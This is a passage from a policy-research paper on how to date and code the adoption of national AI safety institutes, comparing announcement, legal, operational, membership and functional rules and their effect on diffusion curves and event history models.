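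The existing EU body may still have affected that choice, either by making a national institute seem unnecessary or by showing the German government what expertise it lacked. Pralle and colleagues report that the government wants its institute to complement the AI Act's arrangements without duplicating them. Virkkunen seems to expect both EU and national bodies to continue, since Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that she called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations.

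A dataset can handle this with two extra columns. One records the level of the authority that created each body. Digital Policy Alert, for example, labels the Commission's decision "supranational". The other records whether an EU-level body already covered a country when its own government decided. In a study of countries, the main analysis should leave out the EU and use the second column to test for its influence. A second analysis can add the EU as one jurisdiction to see whether the result changes.

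## Existing agencies designated as AI safety institutes

The European Commission founded its AI Office for another purpose and later gave it the role of a safety institute, and several national governments have also built institutes from existing bodies. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *J-AISI Report 2024* observes that countries organise policy and technical work differently, which makes coordination between them harder. These differences also make it harder to date a country's adoption, because an older body may have been founded, funded and staffed before AI safety institutes existed.

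Governments have used existing organisations in four ways:

- A new unit inside an old agency: the agency carries on with its other work, and the unit has its own name, head and tasks.
- An old centre with a new title: the whole centre takes on the role, usually alongside its earlier work.
- A federation of existing bodies: several organisations keep their own staff and budgets but follow a common programme.
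- A hub that funds outside partners: a central office pays universities or companies to do the technical work.

For each institute, the coder should record whether the government added a mandate, money or staff on the day it announced the role, or only gave the agency a name.

### Japan: a new unit inside an old agency

Japan's government launched its institute on 14 February 2024 inside an existing government-funded body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), with a new name, mandate and director. *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), the announcement by the economy ministry (METI), names Akiko Murakami as director and lists three provisional tasks: studying standards for safety evaluation, studying evaluation methods, and working with institutes abroad. It gives no budget or staff numbers.

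This is the easiest of the four forms to assign a date to, because the unit has its own launch date and the coder can ignore when IPA began. CFG's table gives 4 February 2024, which is ten days too early, so the coder should use the ministry's date of 14 February.

The form of Japan's institute is less certain. *Data related activities in AISI and IPA* (Hiramoto, 2025) describes it as a "virtual organization" of ten ministries and five related bodies. At the launch, the ministry had named nine ministries and four agencies. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025), the institute had twelve ministries and five organisations by August 2025, its secretariat was in IPA, and a council led by the Cabinet Office reviewed government policy. On that description, the institute is partly a federation.

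A workable rule is to classify an institute by where its day-to-day staff work. Under this rule, Japan's institute is a unit inside IPA, and South Korea's is likewise a unit inside a state research institute. A coder who chose "federation" should still use the launch date, because waiting until every partner had joined would give no clear date.

### Singapore: an old centre with a new title

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's agency for digital industry, launched the Digital Trust Centre on 1 June 2022 at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) describes S$50 million of funding from IMDA and the National Research Foundation. The centre was to research "trust technologies", help companies turn the research into products, give businesses a place to try out data-sharing tools, and train 100 specialists.

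Trust technologies included ways to analyse data without exposing it and to verify how an AI system performs. EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies* also lists digital identity and names Lam Kwok Yan as executive director. The centre's mandate covered trustworthy digital services in general and did not focus particularly on advanced models.

IMDA made the centre Singapore's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU Singapore's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists four research areas for the new role:

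- methods for testing and evaluating AI models;
- safe design, development and deployment;
- reducing the risks of AI-generated content;
- research to inform governance and policy.

Neither IMDA nor the university announced new money or staff when the mandate grew. The Digital Trust Centre still describes its funding as a S$50 million grant that began on 1 October 2022. In 2024, CFG could not determine how much of the grant remained.

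IMDA also makes it harder to decide which body to code. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* lists IMDA as the overall government agency for the institute, responsible for policy and international relations, and as the centre's partner in the technical work. IMDA regulates telecommunications and media. If a definition excludes regulators, the codebook must specify whether the institute being coded is the centre or the agency above it, much as it must separate the EU AI Office from its safety unit.

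### Founding date or designation date

Singapore comes before or after Britain depending on the date the coder chooses.

| Date used for Singapore | Compared with the British taskforce, announced 24 April 2023 | Compared with the British institute, launched 2 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2022, centre launched | 327 days earlier | 519 days earlier |
| 1 October 2022, grant begins | 205 days earlier | 397 days earlier |
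| 22 May 2024, centre designated | 394 days later | 202 days later |

*Own calculation.*

If Singapore's adoption is coded by the agency's founding date, Singapore cannot have followed anyone, and a statistical model might even treat Britain as influenced by Singapore. The designation date makes Singapore a follower, because Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada had all announced institutes by then. IMDA's account of the new role mentions discussions with the British and American institutes, so Singapore's officials knew of them.

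Some evidence supports using the founding date. The centre's original work included evaluating whether AI systems were trustworthy, and CFG traces Singapore's approach to a model from 2019. At the centre's launch, the government also presented A.I. Verify, a toolkit companies could use to test their AI systems. But IMDA and Singapore's data-protection commission developed the toolkit, and its purpose was to let companies demonstrate responsible AI in general.

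The designation date is better for a study of diffusion. Singapore's government decided in 2022 to have a centre for digital trust and in 2024 to have an AI safety institute, and only the second decision could be a response to the British model. The founding date belongs in a separate column, where it can help explain why Singapore was able to act quickly.

The coder should reject the dates in some other sources. Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA*, a French policy paper, says Singapore announced its institute at the end of 2023 together with Britain and the United States, but IMDA places the designation in 2024. The British press release on the Seoul agreement already counted Singapore's institute on 21 May 2024, a day before the date NTU gives.

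### France: a federation of existing bodies

France's first step came on 23 May 2024, when Inria, the national research institute for digital science, and LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, agreed to set up an AI evaluation centre. LNE said the centre would aim to develop ways to evaluate general-purpose models, build tests for systems covered by the EU's AI Act, and run a regular international evaluation campaign. The agreement only set out plans, so its date is weak evidence that work had begun. CFG's table nevertheless lists the centre under 1 July 2024.

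By December 2024, at least one official thought France already had an AI safety institute. In ActuIA's *After ChatGPT SNIA review as of December 7 2024* (2024), Guillaume Avrin, the national coordinator for AI, reasons that France is the only EU member state in the international network and "thus" has one. Avrin was applying the membership rule eight weeks before the French government launched its national institute.

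The French government launched INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, on 31 January 2025. It brings together Inria, LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, and PEReN, a state centre of expertise on digital regulation. Its three missions are evaluating the reliability and performance of models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation (LNE, 2025). The secretariat for defence and national security leads it together with the government's enterprise directorate.

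Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) reports that the government created INESIA without a new legal structure. Fabien Le Voyer, the director of Inria's AI programme, says in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that it has no legal personality. A legal-creation rule that requires a separate body would exclude France, as well as Germany's initial virtual institute.

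Le Voyer adds that the partners had already worked together on these subjects for more than a year. The name, the shared leadership and the common strategy were new. France 2030, a national investment programme, supported the institute, though LNE gives no amount. INESIA's remit also extends beyond advanced models to other AI systems that the AI Act regulates. This does not disqualify it, because under the minimum requirements the remit need only include advanced models.

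Evidence of INESIA's recent activity is indirect and includes reported exchanges with Germany's new institute. LaLIST's *Billet : Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reports that Inria has launched a €13.5 million programme to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI systems. This programme resembles the research programme Le Voyer expected Inria to lead for INESIA, but the coder should confirm the connection before recording the money as INESIA's.

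France's arrangements may change again. On 30 April 2026 the prime minister announced a national authority for digital affairs and AI, according to a hearing record from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. If that authority takes over coordinating INESIA, the coder should record a new host, and should record an exit only if the evaluation work stops.

### India: a hub that funds outside partners

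India's electronics minister announced the country's institute on 30 January 2025, one day before the French launch. The Indian institute uses a hub-and-spoke model. The hub belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, and the spokes are universities, research institutes and companies that carry out projects.

The mission had already selected eight responsible AI projects in October 2024, on topics such as reducing bias and making a trained model forget particular data. Public money for outside partners therefore came before the institute was named. As with Singapore, a coder who counted this activity could assign an earlier adoption date.

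A hub-and-spoke institute can have at least three starting dates: the announcement, the first award to a partner, and the partner's first result. Whether it counts also depends on what its partners study. Araujo and colleagues noted that Indian discussions prioritized AI's effects on health, education and agriculture, while accepting that safety was relevant. A project on bias in crop-insurance software would not meet the minimum requirements, but a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Hindi would.

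Stanford HAI's entry for India is too old to show whether the institute is operating now. For now, the announcement date is firm, but the operational date should stay blank until the coder has a dated safety test or technical publication from the hub or one of its partners.

The next table compares the four governments' additions on the day they announced or launched their institutes.

| Case | Mandate | Money | People | Name |
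|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 14 February 2024 | new, provisional | none stated | new director | new |
| Singapore, 22 May 2024 | extended to AI safety | none stated | none stated | new title beside the old name |
| France, 31 January 2025 | new, shared by four bodies | national support, amount not stated | staff of the four bodies | new |
| India, 30 January 2025 | new | through an existing programme | partners' staff | new |

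*Own compilation.*

All four governments added or extended a mandate, but none clearly announced a new budget for its institute. Requiring a new budget would exclude all four on the day in question, including Japan, which Araujo and colleagues place in the first wave. A new or extended mandate is a better test than a new budget of whether a designation changed anything.

### Dating adoption from the first documented work

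A coder could avoid choosing between the founding and the designation by dating adoption from the body's first documented work on advanced AI safety. A piece of work would have to meet four conditions:

- It has a date and a public record.
- It concerns advanced general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.
- It deals with dangerous capabilities, harmful failures or safeguards.
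- The designated body did the work or commissioned it.

Tests, testing tools and technical guides would qualify, but agreements, grants, workshops and promises of future tests would not. Unlike the operational rule, this rule does not require a named head. It can also give an adoption date earlier than the designation if the body was already doing the work.

The Singaporean centre's 2022 programme fails the second condition, so the rule avoids the implausible result that Singapore was the first adopter. The earliest clear candidate is IMDA's *Project Moonshot* (2024), published on 31 May, nine days after the designation. Moonshot is an open-source tool for evaluating AI models, and the institute has since used it in tests with other members of the network.

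Moonshot counts only if the coder treats IMDA and the centre as one institute. Their division of labour supports doing so, but IMDA's earlier publications on evaluating language models would then count too and might make the date even earlier. If only the centre counts, the evidence is less exact, because CFG wrote in September 2024 that Singapore had already red-teamed a frontier model but did not name the testers or give the date.

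The institute's later work is harder to code because it is undated. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes a joint study with its South Korean counterpart on whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks. It also studied with the Canadian institute whether language models used as judges give consistent verdicts across languages. The data-leakage study clearly meets the second and third conditions, while the work on judges is research on testing methods.

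Japan's adoption could reasonably be dated to 18 September 2024, when its institute published a guide to evaluating AI safety. That is seven months after the institute's launch and would put Japan behind Singapore, whereas Japan comes first if adoption is dated by designation. The reversal is fragile because it compares a testing tool or a test in Singapore with a written guide in Japan.

France shows why the conditions need to be narrow. By early 2025, France's LNE had specialised in measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotic systems. If any evaluation of AI counted, France would be coded as having adopted an AI safety institute by about 2010, more than a decade before Britain.

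INESIA's early work is harder to judge. Le Voyer described a planned public ranking of language models in French, partly based on questions from the baccalauréat, the national school-leaving exam. The ranking fails the third condition because it measures performance. Inria had also contributed, through INESIA, to a report on AI's cybersecurity risks for the Paris summit of February 2025. The coder would have to read the report to decide whether it deals with advanced models closely enough.

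| Case | Designation or launch | First documented work |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 14 February 2024 | 18 September 2024, if a guide is enough |
| Singapore | 22 May 2024 | 31 May 2024 at the latest, counting IMDA; September 2024 at the latest, from CFG's statement |
| India | 30 January 2025 | blank |
| France | 31 January 2025 | February 2025, if the cybersecurity report qualifies |

*Own coding.*

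The rule works well for excluding an agency's irrelevant earlier work and institutes that exist only in name, but it is a poor measure of when a government decided to have an institute. The date it gives also depends on how much a body publishes.

It works better as a check on the designation date. The coder would date adoption from the designation or launch and keep the case only if qualifying work appears within 18 months, the same limit suggested for announced institutes. Singapore passes because its evidence came within four months, and Japan passes if the guide counts as qualifying work. India's 18 months ended on 30 July 2026, so the coder should search for dated work by its partners before deciding whether to keep India.

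### Relabelling and existing capacity

Critics of counting designations can argue that a government could get credit for an institute, and perhaps a seat in the network, by giving an old laboratory a new title. Singapore's designation came with no stated increase in money or staff, and the institute's website describes the centre's aims in almost the same terms as in 2022. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues did not have enough information to say whether the centre had become similar to the first-wave institutes. A dataset that gives such a change the same weight as Britain's £100 million taskforce may exaggerate how far the institutes have spread.

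Excluding designations, however, penalises governments that use existing agencies. CFG suggests that older institutions may benefit from established processes and expertise, and cites Singapore as evidence that institutes built on them need not start slowly. Araujo and colleagues report that some analysts criticise the early institutes for possibly duplicating existing organisations, such as standards bodies. A small country with few specialists has good reason to keep them in one place, and a coding rule should not treat that choice as a failure to adopt.

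New bodies are also hard to distinguish from reused ones. CFG counts the American and Japanese institutes as built from the ground up, although both began inside older agencies and the Japanese one draws on several other agencies. A rule that excluded every institute with an older host agency would remove the United States from the list of adopters.

A title alone is weak evidence, so the relabelling objection has merit, but Singapore has become a poor example of it since its institute took part in joint tests. Recent agreements add some support. GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* describes cooperation on research and safety testing that involves both countries' designated institutes. TechNode Global reports an agreement between IMDA and Microsoft on evaluation methods, in which the institute takes part in work on government access to frontier models.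 These agreements are commitments to future work, so the joint tests remain the better evidence.

The 18-month check should also apply to institutes that governments present as new. Japan's institute, too, began with a title, a director and a provisional list of tasks. At that stage, an outside coder had no more evidence of testing there than at a relabelled centre.

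## How each rule changes the diffusion curve

How a researcher codes a designated centre determines only one row of a dataset. To see how much such decisions matter, the researcher has to apply all five dating rules to the same cases and compare the curves. The cases here are the eleven Seoul signatories, Kenya, India and a newcomer, Malaysia.

Malaysia's prime minister launched a state corporation called AI Malaysia on 28 July 2026, according to MyDIGITAL's *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026). GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute to steer national AI* reports that the launch also introduced the Malaysia AI Safety Institute, which will help regulators and companies evaluate AI risks. This satisfies the announcement rule, but Malaysia's row is provisional because GovInsider does not mention tests of advanced general-purpose models. The corporation took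 over the work of the National AI Office, which was founded in December 2024. Dating the institute from that office's founding would place Malaysia more than a year and a half too early.

Kore and Dhawan also name Israel and Brazil among the countries with emerging institutes. They give no founding dates, and they describe Brazil's as focused on environmental applications, so the table excludes both. Counting them would add two to the announcement totals from the end of 2025. Other governments may have founded institutes that the English-language press did not cover.

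### The dates under each rule

Each column needs to apply the same standard to every jurisdiction. The announcement column records the first specific commitment, so a signature at the Seoul summit does not count. The legal column records the day a statute or formal government decision took effect, and a press release does not qualify. For South Korea, the legal column uses the AI Basic Act, which the OECD describes as the legal basis for the institute.

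The operational column counts adoption from the first sign that the body was working. The functional column counts it from the first documented test, testing tool or technical guide on the risks of advanced models by any public body.

Australia's operational date is the hardest to pin down. Digital Policy Alert's *Australian Government announced establishment of Australian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* records that the government expected the institute to begin work in early 2026. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, reports a minister's account of the institute's tasks, the first of which is to analyse and test new models. Neither source gives a starting day, so the table lists 2026 with a question mark.

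In the table, "by" means the event happened on or before that date. A question mark means the source is weak or a careful coder could dispute the date. "No date" means the event may have happened but dated evidence is missing. An empty cell means no event of that kind is known.

| Jurisdiction | Announcement | Legal creation | Operational | Membership | Functional equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
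| United Kingdom | 26 Oct 2023 | | 2 Nov 2023 | 21 Nov 2024 | by 7 Sep 2023? |
| United States | 1 Nov 2023 | | 7 Feb 2024 | 21 Nov 2024 | by Jul 2024 |
| Japan | by 14 Feb 2024 | | 14 Feb 2024 | 21 Nov 2024 | by 18 Sep 2024 |
| Canada | 7 Apr 2024 | | 12 Nov 2024 | 21 Nov 2024 | by Jul 2026? |
| South Korea | May 2024 | 22 Jan 2026 | 27 Nov 2024 | 21 Nov 2024 | by Nov 2026? |
| Singapore | 22 May 2024 | | 22 May 2024 | 21 Nov 2024 | by 31 May 2024 |
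| European Union | 29 May 2024? | 21 Feb 2024 | 16 Jun 2024? | 21 Nov 2024 | by 9 Oct 2026 |
| India | 30 Jan 2025 | | no date | | no date |
| France | 31 Jan 2025 | | by Feb 2025? | 21 Nov 2024 | by Feb 2025? |
| Australia | 25 Nov 2025 | | 2026? | 21 Nov 2024 | no date |
| Germany | 8 Jun 2026 | 8 Jun 2026 | by early Aug 2026 | | no date |
| Malaysia | 28 Jul 2026? | | no date | | no date |
| Kenya | | | | 21 Nov 2024 | |
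| Italy | | | | | |

*Own compilation.*

The membership dates come from NIST's list of the ten initial members and the launch date in the network's mission statement. The next table gives the sources for the other dates.

| Jurisdiction | Sources |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Sunak's speech (announcement); the launch at Bletchley (operational); CFG, for the taskforce's first progress report (functional) |
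| United States | Commerce Department, for the institute and its director; the institute's draft guidance on misuse (functional) |
| Japan | METI's launch notice (announcement, operational); the institute's evaluation guide (functional) |
| Canada | Trudeau's announcement; the institute's opening (operational); AI Security Institute, for a Canadian paper on evaluation (functional) |
| South Korea | the government's plan for the institute (announcement); the AI Basic Act (legal); the institute's opening (operational); Singapore AI Safety Institute, for an undated joint study (functional) |
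| Singapore | NTU Singapore (announcement, operational); IMDA, for the Moonshot testing tool (functional) |
| European Union | European Commission (announcement); AGORA (legal); Swipe Insight (operational); Stanciuc (functional) |
| India | the electronics minister's announcement |
| France | LNE (announcement); Inria, for its contribution to a cybersecurity report (operational, functional) |
| Australia | Digital Policy Alert (announcement, planned start); ADM+S Centre (tasks) |
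| Germany | Pralle and colleagues |
| Malaysia | MyDIGITAL and GovInsider |

*Own compilation.*

Correcting a few of these dates could change a total. Japan's comes from a launch notice, and governments usually promise an institute before they launch it, so an earlier commitment might put Japan in 2023. For Canada, OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026) dates the announcement to November 2024, the month the institute opened. The April date is better because it comes from the prime minister who made the commitment, but a coder who used the OECD date would count one fewer adopter in June 2024.

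The functional dates rest on the weakest evidence. Britain's comes from a progress report by a team that was being assembled to evaluate models, not from a completed test, so a stricter coder could record no adopters in 2023. NIST provides firmer evidence for three countries. By 20 November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. If only tests counted, Japan's guide, Canada's paper and France's report would no longer qualify.

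### Cumulative adopters

The next table shows the number of adopters under each rule on five dates. Entries marked "no date" do not count. The median is the middle adoption date among adopters, or the midpoint between the two middle dates if the number of adopters is even.

| Rule | 31 Dec 2023 | 30 Jun 2024 | 31 Dec 2024 | 31 Dec 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | First adopter | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
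| Announcement | 2 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 12 | United Kingdom | late May 2024 |
| Legal creation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | European Union | 22 Jan 2026 |
| Operational | 1 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | United Kingdom | late Aug 2024 |
| Membership | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | ten tied | 21 Nov 2024 |
| Functional equivalence | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | United Kingdom | by early Dec 2024 |

*Own calculation.*

If a jurisdiction counts as adopting when it announces an institute, the curve rises in steps. Seven jurisdictions adopted in about seven months, three of them in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. No others followed for eight months, until India and France announced institutes on consecutive days in January 2025. Five jurisdictions adopted in the 30 months after May 2024, so the curve is still rising, but more slowly.

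The operational curve is more gradual because preparation time varied by country. Japan and Singapore had a working body on the day of the announcement, while Canada and South Korea needed about half a year. By the end of 2024 the two curves had met, with the same seven jurisdictions counted under both rules.

The membership rule produces a single step followed by a flat line. Its final total of ten matches that of the operational rule, but it includes Kenya and leaves out Germany.

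Under the legal-creation rule, the curve is almost flat for two years and then rises in 2026. Only two countries account for the rise, so it is weak evidence that a wave is starting. One gave an existing institute a basis in law, and the other approved a new institute. Dating South Korea by the passage of its act in December 2024 would remove half of the rise.

The functional curve also seems to speed up in 2026, when Canada, the European Union and South Korea enter. These are the latest possible dates for all three, so the increase reflects when evidence became public. If the evidence is sound, the true curve cannot lie below these counts, but it may lie well above them in earlier years.

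### From announcement to operation

Canada has the longest known gap between announcement and operation, at 219 days. South Korea's is between 180 and 210 days, depending on which day in May the government announced its plan. The gap is 98 days for the United States, about two months at most for Germany, and a week for the United Kingdom if both dates refer to the institute rather than the earlier taskforce.

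Canada's gap is the longest only if it is measured from the April announcement. With the OECD's date of November 2024 instead, Canada's gap almost disappears and South Korea's becomes the longest. Australia's gap could also exceed Canada's if the Australian institute began work after 2 July 2026.

India might have waited longer than any of them. By 30 November 2026, 669 days after the minister's announcement, there was no dated evidence of work from the hub or its partners. That is three times the Canadian gap, but India's actual gap is not yet known because the institute may have started without leaving a public record. Leaving India out of an average could make institutes look quicker to open than they are.

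### The European Union, Singapore and the renamed institutes

The disputed cases are easiest to compare if the researcher changes one decision at a time. The baseline below uses the announcement rule, counts the EU once, dates Singapore by its designation, and keeps the renamed British and American institutes.

| Treatment | 31 Dec 2023 | 30 Jun 2024 | 31 Dec 2024 | 31 Dec 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
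| Starting point | 2 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| EU excluded | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| EU spread over 27 member states | 2 | 33 | 33 | 35 | 36 |
| Singapore dated by its centre's founding | 3 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Renamed institutes recorded as exits | 2 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Renamed institutes deleted from the start | 0 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

*Own calculation. With 27 member states, the EU's date replaces the French and German dates. With exits, the figures show institutes still counted on each date.*

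Counting the EU's adoption once for each member state turns a curve with several steps into one large jump, with 27 of the 36 adoptions falling on a single day in May 2024. It also makes the differences between the rules harder to see in the final totals.

| Rule, 30 November 2026 | EU excluded | EU counted once | EU spread over 27 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 11 | 12 | 36 |
| Legal creation | 2 | 3 | 28 |
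| Operational | 9 | 10 | 34 |
| Membership | 9 | 10 | 35 |
| Functional equivalence | 7 | 8 | 33 |

*Own calculation.*

When the EU is counted once, there are four times as many adopters under the announcement rule as under the legal-creation rule, but less than a third more when its 27 member states are counted separately. One decision by the European Commission then supplies most of the cases in every row, so the smaller gap could mislead a researcher into thinking that the findings are robust to the choice of rule.

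Dating Singapore's adoption by the founding of its Digital Trust Centre adds one adopter to the total for the end of 2023 and changes no later count. It also starts the curve 512 days earlier and makes Singapore the first adopter.

Coding the two renamed institutes as exits lowers the count by two from the 2025 figure onwards but leaves earlier figures unchanged. Searching by today's names removes both institutes from the whole period, which makes Japan the first adopter and moves the median adoption date from late May to the end of September 2024.

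There is good reason to keep both the AI Security Institute and the American centre in the count. The institute has compared the cyberattack capabilities of recent open models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with those of closed models. NIST reported in February 2026 that the American centre had drafted best practices for automated benchmark tests.

### Which choices matter most

The next table ranks the choices by the largest change each makes to the announcement count on any of the five dates. It also includes the option of treating a signature at Seoul as an announcement, which gives totals of 2, 11, 11, 12 and 13.

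| Choice | Largest change in the count | Change in the median date | First adopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread the EU over 27 states | 26 more | a few days | United Kingdom |
| Use the legal-creation rule | 9 fewer | about 20 months later | European Union |
| Use the membership rule | 7 fewer | about 6 months later | ten tied |
| Use the functional-equivalence rule | 5 fewer | up to 6 months later | United Kingdom |
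| Count signatures at Seoul | 4 more | a few days earlier | United Kingdom |
| Delete the renamed institutes | 2 fewer | about 4 months later | Japan |
| Use the operational rule | 2 fewer | about 3 months later | United Kingdom |
| Date Singapore by founding | 1 more | less than two weeks earlier | Singapore |
| Exclude the EU | 1 fewer | a few days | United Kingdom |

*Own calculation. Choices with equal changes in the count are in order of their effect on the median or the first adopter.*

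The ranking of coding rules by effect depends on the measure. Crediting the EU's adoption to each of its 27 member states triples the final total but barely moves the median adoption date, because the added adoptions fall close to the old median. A paper that reported only medians would hide the most consequential decision in its dataset. The coding of Singapore has little effect on the count, but it is one of the few decisions that can change which country counts as the first adopter.

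The two choices at the top are among the hardest to defend in a study of government decisions. If the researcher rejects both, dates adoption by announcement or operation, and keeps the renamed institutes, the remaining uncertainty is modest. With Singapore dated by designation and the EU excluded or counted once, the total is six or seven at the end of 2024 and between nine and twelve in November 2026.

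### Jurisdictions that have not adopted yet

Jurisdictions that have not adopted by the time a dataset ends are called right-censored. For Italy and Kenya, the announcement data show only that neither had adopted by 30 November 2026. Either may still adopt later, so recording them as permanent refusals would be wrong.

Dropping such cases is also wrong, because the median dates above then describe only the governments that have already acted. A better median asks when half of all the jurisdictions under observation had adopted. Since all 14 here are observed until the same day, the calculation is simple. If *N*(*t*) is the number of adopters by time *t*, the share that has not adopted is

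*S*(*t*) = 1 − *N*(*t*)/14,

and the median is the date on which *S*(*t*) first falls to one half, which happens with the seventh adoption.

| Rule | Median among adopters only | Date when half of the 14 had adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | late May 2024 | end of May 2024 |
| Legal creation | 22 Jan 2026 | not reached |
| Operational | late Aug 2024 | 27 Nov 2024 |
| Membership | 21 Nov 2024 | 21 Nov 2024 |
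| Functional equivalence | by early Dec 2024 | by 9 Oct 2026 |

*Own calculation.*

The announcement median hardly changes, because only two jurisdictions are censored under that rule. The functional median moves by almost two years. The legal-creation rule has no median, because 11 of the 14 jurisdictions have not adopted, and January 2026 is only the middle date among the three that have.

These figures still depend on which countries are on the list. It includes India and Malaysia because they founded institutes, but leaves out dozens of countries that founded none. If the risk set were the 193 members of the United Nations, the announcement rule would give 11 adopters (5.7%), excluding the EU, and no rule would give anything close to the 50% adoption needed for a median adoption time.

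The dataset's closing date also affects the curve. Germany approved its institute on 8 June 2026. A dataset that ended eight days earlier, on 31 May, would show ten announcements and a gap of six months since the last one, and a researcher might reasonably conclude that adoption was tailing off.

### Why an S-shaped curve proves little

Diffusion studies often look for an S-shaped curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as few possible adopters remain. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

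*N*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))),

where *K* is the ceiling that the number of adopters approaches, *r* is the speed of the rise and *m* is the date when the curve reaches half of *K*. Researchers who fit it usually want the ceiling, because it predicts how far the policy will spread.

Three equally spaced counts are enough to fix all three unknowns. If the counts are *a*, *b* and *c*, the ceiling is

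*K* = [*b*²(*a* + *c*) − 2*abc*] / (*b*² − *ac*).

The announcement counts at the ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025 were 2, 7 and 10, which give a ceiling of *K* = (49 × 12 − 280) / (49 − 20), or 10.6. The curve passes exactly through all three points, but three unknowns can usually be made to fit three numbers, so the exact fit is little evidence that the curve is right. Eleven months after the end of 2025, the count had reached 12, above the estimated ceiling.

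| Rule | Counts at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025 | Fitted ceiling | Count on 30 Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 2, 7, 10 | 10.6 | 12 |
| Operational | 1, 7, 8 | 8.0 | 10 |
| Functional equivalence | 1, 4, 5 | 5.1 | 8 |

*Own calculation. The other two rules have a count of zero at the end of 2023, a value that a logistic curve never reaches.*

The prediction failed under all three rules, although late evidence may partly explain the failure under the functional rule. Using all twelve announcement dates instead of three totals would help less than it seems, because each cumulative count includes the one before it, so the points are not independent, and the last few adoptions largely determine the ceiling. If Australia had announced its institute six weeks later, in early January 2026, the announcement counts would have been 2, 7 and 9, and the fitted ceiling would have been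 9.3.

The choice of jurisdictions can also make the curve level off by itself. A curve drawn from a list of 14 jurisdictions cannot rise above 14, so it must flatten once most of them have adopted, even if governments outside the list are still adopting.

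## How each rule changes the inferred mechanism

An adoption curve shows how fast institutes spread, but not why governments set them up. To study causes, researchers compare the governments that adopted in a given period with those that could have but didn't. The usual method is event history analysis, which models how the hazard of adoption depends on each jurisdiction's own traits and on what other jurisdictions have already done. It uses every adoption date twice, as the outcome for the country that adopted and as a possible influence on those still deciding, so changing the coding rule affects both the outcome and the predictors.

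### Event history analysis

Policy diffusion researchers first used event history analysis to study American state lotteries. Earlier scholars had explained a state's new policies either by conditions inside the state or by the example of its neighbours, and had tested the two explanations separately. *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry 1990) tested them together. Its data had one row per state per year from 1964, when New Hampshire adopted the first modern lottery, to 1986. A row took the value 1 if the state adopted a lottery that year and 0 if it didn't, and a state had no rows after the year it adopted.

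Only about 3% of the 857 rows in the main model were adoptions, but that was enough to show that a state was more likely to adopt a lottery if more of its neighbors already had one, even after allowing for income, elections, public finances and religion.

Berry and Berry used a probit model, which converts a weighted sum of the explanatory variables into a probability with the normal curve. A logit model gives similar results and is easier to interpret. For AI safety institutes, with one row per jurisdiction per month, it would be

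log( *h*(*i*,*t*) / [1 − *h*(*i*,*t*)] ) = *α*(*t*) + *β* · *x*(*i*,*t*−1) + *ρ* · Σ *w*(*i*,*j*) · *A*(*j*,*t*−1),

where the sum runs over every other jurisdiction *j*.

- *h*(*i*,*t*) is the hazard for jurisdiction *i* in month *t*. The left side of the equation is the log-odds of adoption.
- *α*(*t*) covers whatever changes for everyone over time, such as advances in AI.
- *x*(*i*,*t*−1) is a domestic trait, such as the size of the country's AI industry, measured a month earlier so that adoption cannot have caused it. *β* is its effect. A real model would have several such traits.
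- *A*(*j*,*t*−1) is 1 if jurisdiction *j* had adopted by the end of the previous month and 0 if it hadn't.
- *w*(*i*,*j*) is the weight of *j*'s example for *i*. It might be high for a close ally and zero for a country that *i* ignores.
- *ρ* is the strength of influence. If it is positive, earlier adoptions elsewhere make adoption more likely.

Suppose every weight is 1, *ρ* is 0.2 and a government has a 3% chance of adopting this month. Three additional earlier adopters would multiply its odds of adopting by e^0.6, or about 1.8, raising its chance to 5.3%.

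If all earlier adopters have equal weight, their count is the same for every jurisdiction still at risk in a given month and changes only with time. If the model also allows each month its own value of *α*(*t*), the researcher cannot separate the count's effect from the month's and so cannot estimate *ρ*. Berry and Berry could distinguish between states because each has different neighbours. A study of institutes also needs weights that differ between countries, and choosing them requires a theory of which countries influence which.

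### Moving one date by six months

South Korea announced its institute in May 2024 and opened it on 27 November, about six months later. The table shows how the monthly data change if only South Korea's date changes and the other 13 jurisdictions from the previous section keep their announcement dates.

| | South Korea dated May 2024 | South Korea dated November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier adopters when South Korea adopts | 4 | 6 |
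| Hazard in May 2024 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Hazard in November 2024 | 0 of 7 (0%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
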